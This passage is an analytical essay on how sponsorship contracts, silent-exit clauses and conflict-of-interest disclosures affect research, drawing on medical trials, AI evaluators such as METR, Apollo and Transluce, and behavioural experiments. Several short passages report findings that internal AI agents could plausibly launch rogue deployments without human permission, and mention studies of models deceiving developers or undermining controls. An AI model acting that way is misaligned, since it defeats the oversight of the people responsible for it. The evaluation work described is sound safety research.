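A sponsor can use the contract to secure power over a report before there is anything to review. The best figures come from medicine. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols, or research plans, of 647 clinical trials with industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003.

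| What the protocol contained | Trials |
|---|---|
| A company's right to disapprove, or at least review, any publication | 393 |
| An agreement that placed no constraint on the researchers | 39 |
| A reference to a separate agreement that the team could not obtain | 24 |
| No mention of a publication agreement | 191 |
| **Total** | **647** |

Companies had some right over publication in 86% of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement, and in at least 61% of all the trials. These figures include both the right to block a paper and the right only to read and comment on it. The team had recorded the two separately but merged them because the wording was often ambiguous. That ambiguity probably favours the company, since a researcher who isn't sure whether it can block her paper has reason to keep it happy.

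In a smaller Danish study that Kasenda and colleagues cite, Gøtzsche and his co-authors examined 88 protocols and found that industry sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

The terms depended heavily on who was formally responsible for the trial. When a company was responsible, 92% of the protocols that mentioned an agreement gave industry a right to disapprove or review. When the researchers were responsible and industry only provided money, drugs or logistical help, 26% did. Researchers who design their own study and then look for funding are in a better position to refuse a veto than those hired to carry out a company's plan.

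A sponsor with the right to control publication might not use it. In this sample, 60% of company-sponsored trials appeared as full journal articles, the same share as researcher-sponsored trials. However, both groups had some industry support, so the comparison can't rule out suppression. It also doesn't measure changes to the articles that did appear.

Readers seldom learned about these rights. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 published articles with the agreements in their protocols, and 197 of the articles did not mention the agreement. In 25 articles, the authors suggested they had been free to publish as they wished, but 18 of the matching protocols contained a restriction. Some authors may have negotiated better terms after the protocol was approved. Even so, an article's statement about the sponsor's role is weak evidence unless readers can see the contract.

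Medical journal editors advise researchers not to sign agreements that interfere with their access to the full data or their freedom to analyse, interpret and publish it. Larkfield could write those rights into its contract with Tagline, give the company 30 days to comment, and print the clause in the survey report. The medical figures are a good reason to ask how often think tanks accept worse terms, although they are more than 20 years old and don't cover think tanks.

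### Silent exit from METR's risk report

AI evaluators often need information that only the companies have, so they must negotiate over what they can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

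METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some earlier ones, which had required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval.

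The companies could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.

Silent exit can bias the published results even if every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies and finds serious weaknesses at three. Two of the three leave without explanation. The report then covers eight companies, one of which has serious weaknesses, so readers see a rate of about 13% instead of the 30% found across all ten. The evaluator knows this but has agreed not to tell them. Readers cannot tell from the four names on METR's report alone whether a fifth company began the process and left.

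The option of silent exit can influence a report even when no company uses it. An evaluator that knows a company can leave will hesitate to contest a small redaction, because it might lose everything it has learned. METR acknowledges something close to this. It offered silent exit because its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Dropping weak claims is good practice, but if an evaluator applies a stricter test to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, its report will favor the companies.

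METR's agreement with the companies was reasonable for a first attempt, because no law required them to take part, there was no established process to follow, and stricter terms might have resulted in no report. It would be harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. An evaluator could instead publish the list of participants before testing begins. A company could still withdraw and keep its secrets, but readers would know it had withdrawn. Medical researchers use public trial registers for much the same purpose.

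Readers also need to know when an evaluator has not judged whether keeping evidence private was justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR tried to mark where this evidence informed its own conclusions, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

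### Contracts refused and details withheld

FAR.AI, which does some consulting for AI companies, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it keeps the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and that it has turned down contracts restricting this right. It will not sign anything that would limit its freedom to comment on publicly available models. It may delay or withhold a result to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a weakness before the company has fixed it, but not to protect a company from competition.

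This distinction is useful because a finding can be both dangerous and embarrassing. Suppose FAR.AI discovers a prompt that makes a chatbot give instructions for building a weapon. Publishing the prompt would help criminals, while reporting that it exists would mostly hurt the chatbot's reputation. FAR.AI's rule justifies withholding the prompt, but not hiding the weakness after the company has had time to fix it. The rule is weaker for models that are not yet public, because the nondisclosure agreements FAR.AI signs often cover its results on them.

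Apollo Research assigns every new project the highest level of privacy by default, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely has to justify it. It then publishes with "varying degrees of openness", depending on the benefits and risks, and redacts sensitive information. This is a sensible precaution for a group that studies how AI models might deceive their developers, since a detailed description of a successful deception could help someone reproduce it.

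Keeping research secret by default also makes it easy to hide an inconvenient result without anyone ordering it. People who want to release a finding that would upset a client have to argue for it, and the finding stays unpublished unless they succeed. Apollo could reduce this risk by having someone with no responsibility for clients decide on safety redactions, and by publishing the general conclusion whenever it withholds the details.

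### When the sponsor is also the employer

Researchers inside an AI company usually have no publication contract that they could refuse to sign. According to Gizmodo's account of WIRED's December 2025 article, OpenAI had grown wary of publishing negative findings from its economic research team, including data on the jobs AI might replace. Unwelcome findings about job losses could encourage regulation.

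Tom Cunningham, whose parting message compared the team to an advocacy arm, left in September 2025. He had concluded that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research, according to the news site Briefly's summary of the WIRED article. At least one other team member had left in recent months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The two departures may reflect a serious problem, but people also leave teams for other reasons.

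In its reply about the team's wider scope, OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and to "take agency for outcomes". This can be a reasonable request, since a company that predicts job losses from its own product should perhaps also say what it intends to do about them. But if researchers must have a solution before they can publish a problem, only findings with reassuring conclusions will reach the public.

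Hiring more economists does not change who can block a paper. OpenAI could answer its critics better with a rule that its policy staff cannot block studies. The critics, for their part, would have stronger evidence if they could name a study that OpenAI had blocked, rather than making general complaints. Without either the rule or such an example, outsiders have good reason to read the team's published work carefully and to wonder what has gone unpublished, but not to assume that any particular finding is false.

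### The terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published that month, acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

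Despite their pledges, both companies sought strict control over publications, at least at first. They were still doing so in negotiations on 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic responded that this did not describe all of its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it redacted only confidential information.

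Both companies have since published summaries of their terms, but not the full contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

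SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom once SecureBio finishes reviewing part of a risk report. A trial period is understandable for a new partner with access to secrets. But to become independent of Anthropic, SecureBio must please the company it is reviewing, or at least not alienate it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and sets out protocols for employee interviews, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will spend six weeks checking how well the company tests its models for deception and manipulation, without payment from OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes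 a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

The main publication terms differ even between evaluators at the same company:

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined confidential details | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content |
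| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

All three evaluators can tell readers that evidence is missing, which is clearly better than withdrawing without saying anything. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had declined five of its eight requests for access, readers would give less weight to a favourable conclusion, even without knowing what those five requests covered. They could better judge how far to trust the conclusion, but they still wouldn't have the missing evidence.

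The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but for an internal one they depend entirely on evaluators with access. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on a danger that the public never hears about. The public report won't contain the evidence needed to judge whether the committee would do so.

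Apollo faces a different obstacle. Under terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's records. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI power over the kind of evidence that employees are best placed to provide.

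If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

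Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but they know how OpenAI handles outside reviewers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff and sets different terms for each group. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

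The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, and Transluce says so too. OpenAI also concedes that METR's first assessment, which covers a single large training run, is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is even less like an outside audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

Evaluators with limited access can still publish unfavorable findings. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI allowed that result to be published before the new pilots began. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so its list of granted and declined requests will be one of the first public records of how much an embedded evaluator at OpenAI could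 see.

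## How disclosure and advocacy change advice and trust

Transluce's list of granted and declined requests could both inform readers and change how OpenAI behaves. OpenAI's staff may refuse fewer requests if they know that refusals will become public. They may also feel that the company has done its duty once readers know about the gaps. Researchers have found both reactions in experiments on people who must disclose a conflict of interest. Other experiments test how disclosure and advocacy affect the audience.

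### Advisers who have warned their audience

Disclosure can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins. Some students were advisers and could examine each jar closely. The others, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value of the coins. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For roughly half of this second group, a note in large type told the estimator about the adviser's incentive.

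In the experiment Cain reports in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16 and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Advisers also earned a bonus for an accurate private estimate, so the experimenters could measure how far they exaggerated. Their advice exceeded their private estimates by about $3 when the conflict was hidden and by about $7 when it was disclosed. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69 when they knew about the conflict.

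The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to undervalue them. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes close to the true value, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could make a less accurate estimate. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each adviser kept the same partner throughout and had to write out the disclosure by hand.

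Advisers exaggerated house prices by about $31,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and by about $52,000 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice itself was about $19,000 higher. With disclosure, estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Their estimates were also about $8,000 higher, though that difference could be due to chance. Learning the true prices of earlier houses did not noticeably help them, but they had only two rounds to use the information.

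Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may expect the audience to discount what they say and exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect the researchers call "moral licensing". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in later studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). At Larkfield, a researcher who has printed Tagline's name on the label survey might feel freer to emphasize its most favourable answers.

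Estimators correct too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions on subjects such as the population of the United States, each with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings made no significant difference.

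### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not turn down their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. The adviser's partner saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within ten.

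In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the partner guessed too high. In the second, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose between a similar deal and one that paid them when the partner guessed accurately. The payments differed slightly between the experiments, so comparisons in this table are safest within a single experiment.

| | No choice, conflict hidden | No choice, conflict disclosed | Free to refuse, pay hidden | Free to refuse, pay disclosed |
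|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration in the advice | 29 dots | 92 dots | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Partners who guessed within ten dots | 28% | 13% | 14% | 35% |

When advisers had no choice, disclosure backfired as it had with the jars and houses. Partners who knew about the conflict reported less trust in the advice, yet their guesses averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for partners who did not know.

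When advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, disclosure helped, mainly because fewer of them accepted one. Those who accepted gave similarly biased advice whether or not they had to disclose the conflict. Most who refused gave an ethical reason, and refusing cost them money on average.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 39% with no disclosure, 16% with compulsory disclosure and 23% with voluntary disclosure. However, partners in the voluntary group received a notice if their adviser chose not to disclose. Readers of a think tank report get no such notice when the donor list is missing, unless a journalist or ratings group points out the omission.

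Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that encouraging laboratory results carry over to real life. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The dot experiments are open to this objection because the advisers knew the right answer. Fewer conflicts would be useful even if audiences never caught a lie, but advisers who know that a conflict would require them to lie have an unusually clear reason to refuse it. A researcher who sincerely believes in the labelling bill may not think she has a conflict.

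Advisers outside the laboratory also have reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a coin-jar experiment and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition probably restrains research groups less, because their readers rarely learn whether the findings were accurate.

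### What doctors and reviewers do with a funding statement

Unlike people who are given only an adviser's number, readers of research can usually judge the methods too. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a funding statement changes that judgment. The researchers sent short summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. They randomly varied whether each trial's methods were strong, medium or weak and what the summary disclosed about funding.

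The doctors recognized better methods and trusted the stronger trials more. But when a pharmaceutical company had funded a trial, they considered it less rigorous and were less willing to prescribe the drug, according to NEJM Clinician. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down industry-funded trials by a similar amount whether their quality was high or low.

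According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this result worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on NEJM's own blog, sided with the doctors. It may be reasonable to trust a rigorous trial somewhat less because of who funded it, since standard checks of method can miss a sponsor's influence. The drugs in the experiment did not exist, so it cannot show whether the doctors reduced their trust by the right amount.

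Other doctors have reacted less to disclosure. In a randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosing industry funding did not affect how reliable or relevant they found a trial of a fictitious drug. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received industry funding found the trial more credible, so readers' own ties may matter. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that funding or conflict-of-interest statements had a large effect on confidence in the conclusions.

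The most realistic test took place at a working journal, the Annals of Emergency Medicine. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts there between 2014 and 2018. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' statements about their interests and others did not, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same paper.

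Reviewers who received the statements gave an average overall score of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared an interest, the scores were 2.96 and 2.85. Reviewers who received the statements gave the higher score in both cases, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a change of 0.4 points, the smallest that editors had said would affect their decisions.

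Most reviewers remembered seeing the information. In a survey afterwards, they said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. Yet the scores they said they would have given with the opposite information were almost identical to their actual scores.

John and colleagues suggest why the earlier experiments may have exaggerated the effect. Kesselheim's doctors compared several summaries in a row and knew that the study was about funding, so the disclosure stood out. They may also have answered as they thought a responsible doctor should. The reviewers in the journal trial read one full manuscript and had plenty of other things to criticize.

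The two studies also measured different things. A reviewer who doubts a result can still think it worth publishing, even if the same doubt would stop a doctor from prescribing the drug. The researchers identified commercial funding in only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with declared interests, and the trial was too small to compare types of funder reliably. It covered one journal, which did not tell reviewers how to use the information. John and colleagues propose that editors send papers with serious conflicts to an additional expert on methods. Larkfield could do the same with the survey Tagline paid for.

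### What a policy position costs a scientist

Readers can learn about a researcher's opinions from advocacy, as they can about money from a funding statement. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to a co-author's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?* The post had one of six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

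Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes an experiment in which 1,235 participants each read a single post by Wilson, a climate scientist they didn't know. Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act and even recommend a specific policy without losing credibility. He lost some only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, which could reflect attitudes to nuclear power or to any divisive proposal. Kotcher and colleagues, who published the results in 2017, concluded that climate scientists have considerable freedom to advocate. But the experiment tested a single post, which is much less than a year-long campaign for a bill.

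More recent experiments find that people view scientists slightly less favorably when they engage in activism. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, had American adults read profiles of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first study, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive.

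The second study, with 636 participants, compared a scientist who took part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. Participants again saw the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the activist's field less. James McGann had warned that partisan think tanks would damage the whole sector. This result suggests that such damage can spread in science too, though the effect was small.

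In the first study's profile, the activist scientist also said there was no "strong divide" between research and activism. Participants may have reacted to the rallies, to that admission, or to both. A version in which the scientist described strict rules for keeping research and activism apart would help separate these explanations.

Asking for regulation may be riskier for a scientist's credibility than asking for public education. In an earlier experiment that Thürmer and colleagues describe, a climate scientist was more credible after writing opinion articles that suggested education campaigns than after only providing information. This advantage disappeared when the articles recommended regulation and mandates.

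Average effects can hide differences between audiences. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports a later experiment in which Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* less. They also rated US scientists in general as less informed and less impartial, though this effect was much smaller. Biden supporters' trust in US scientists did not change significantly. If Larkfield Action endorsed a candidate, voters might not distinguish Larkfield Action from Larkfield.

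People also generally view advocacy more favourably than these reactions might suggest. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, majorities in most countries wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. *Public perception of scientists*, an experiment on choosing a local scientific adviser, found that Americans overall preferred someone politically neutral. But Republicans and Democrats both liked scientists who shared their party, so a group that takes a side can gain trust among its allies while losing it elsewhere.

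### The same report under another name

In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), the political scientist Carey Doberstein ran an experiment to test how an organization's name affects the credibility of its work. Government policy analysts rated the credibility of policy studies. Some saw the true author, and others saw the same text attributed to a different kind of source, such as a university academic, a think tank or an advocacy group.

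Analysts found a study from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, much more credible when they thought an academic had written it, according to UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016). The credibility of a university economist's study fell just as sharply when it was labeled as coming from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, another think tank. Doberstein was surprised by the size of the differences, and wrote in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that many policy professionals appear to believe most think tank research lacks credibility.

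The text was identical, so its quality cannot explain why the ratings changed. The label may still have been useful evidence, because an analyst may reasonably suspect an advocacy group of avoiding more questions and leaving out more results. The experiment shows that names affect ratings, but not whether the analysts were too harsh on the think tanks or too generous to the academics.

### Why more trust is not evidence of better research

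Suppose a research organization publishes one sound report and one slanted report, and readers rate their credibility at 7 and 5 out of 10. If the organization then discloses a donor and the ratings fall to 6 and 4, readers trust it less but are no better at telling the reports apart. Advertising a firewall instead might raise the ratings to 8 and 6, which also leaves the gap unchanged. Useful information would widen the gap, perhaps to 7 and 3.

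Researchers can measure that gap only if they know which report is sound, as Sah and Loewenstein did because they had counted the dots. In their second experiment, partners who learned nothing about the advisers' pay gave similar trust ratings to advisers without a conflict (3.5 out of 5) and those with one (3.3). With disclosure, the ratings were 3.7 and 3.1. Average trust across all advisers rose only from about 3.4 to 3.5, so a survey that reported only the average would have missed the improvement.

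Kesselheim's study is a weaker version of this test. Doctors discounted strong and weak trials about equally, so the funding statement did not help them tell the two apart. John and colleagues' trial did not independently measure which manuscripts were right, so its reviewers may have been wrong to ignore the authors' interests, or those interests may have done little harm to the papers.

### What carries over to AI safety groups

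None of these experiments tested AI safety groups, so any lesson for them depends on how similar the situations are. The most useful distinction is whether people can refuse the conflict. An evaluator can turn down a company's fees, and its staff can often avoid owning the company's shares. Requiring the evaluator to disclose such interests might therefore lead it to have fewer of them, as happened with Sah and Loewenstein's advisers.

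An evaluator can't easily avoid depending on a company for access to unreleased models. Disclosing that dependence is still right, but Cain's coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosure could make the evaluator feel free to be less careful. The comparison is loose, because the advisers in those experiments were strangers earning a few dollars in a single session, while professional evaluators put their names on their work and expect to be judged on it for years. The experiments therefore don't show how much more lenient, if at all, a disclosed dependence would make professional evaluators.

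The evidence on readers does not support a confident prediction either. A senator's aide who skims the summary of an AI evaluation has little to read, like the doctors in Kesselheim's study, and other things to think about, like the reviewers in John's. METR's refusal of company money might earn it more of the aide's trust, but the size of the effect in medicine does not apply to AI.

The climate studies on advocacy suggest that a researcher is unlikely to lose most of her credibility by expressing a general opinion about AI risk. Endorsing a divisive bill looks riskier, especially if the people she needs to convince oppose it. But the public may judge AI researchers differently, because opinions about climate scientists had hardened over decades of political argument. *There is not one public* argues that scientists' credibility depends on the audience, including what it believes about their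 motives. Many AI safety researchers have worked for the companies they study or take money from people who invested in those companies, so their motives may be harder to judge than climate scientists'.

None of these experiments showed readers a research charity whose separate affiliate lobbied. Thürmer and Kotcher varied what one scientist did, and Doberstein varied the name on a report. Readers might ignore the affiliate, blame the charity for it, or accept a promise that the lobbyists stay away from the research.

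An AI safety group could test whether describing its firewall makes legislative staff less critical of its research. Each staff member would read one of three versions of an evaluation of an AI model: one that doesn't mention the group's lobbying affiliate, one that discloses it, or one that discloses it and describes the firewall. Half of the copies of each version would contain a serious error in the analysis. The description would be harmful if staff who read it trusted the report more but found the error less often.
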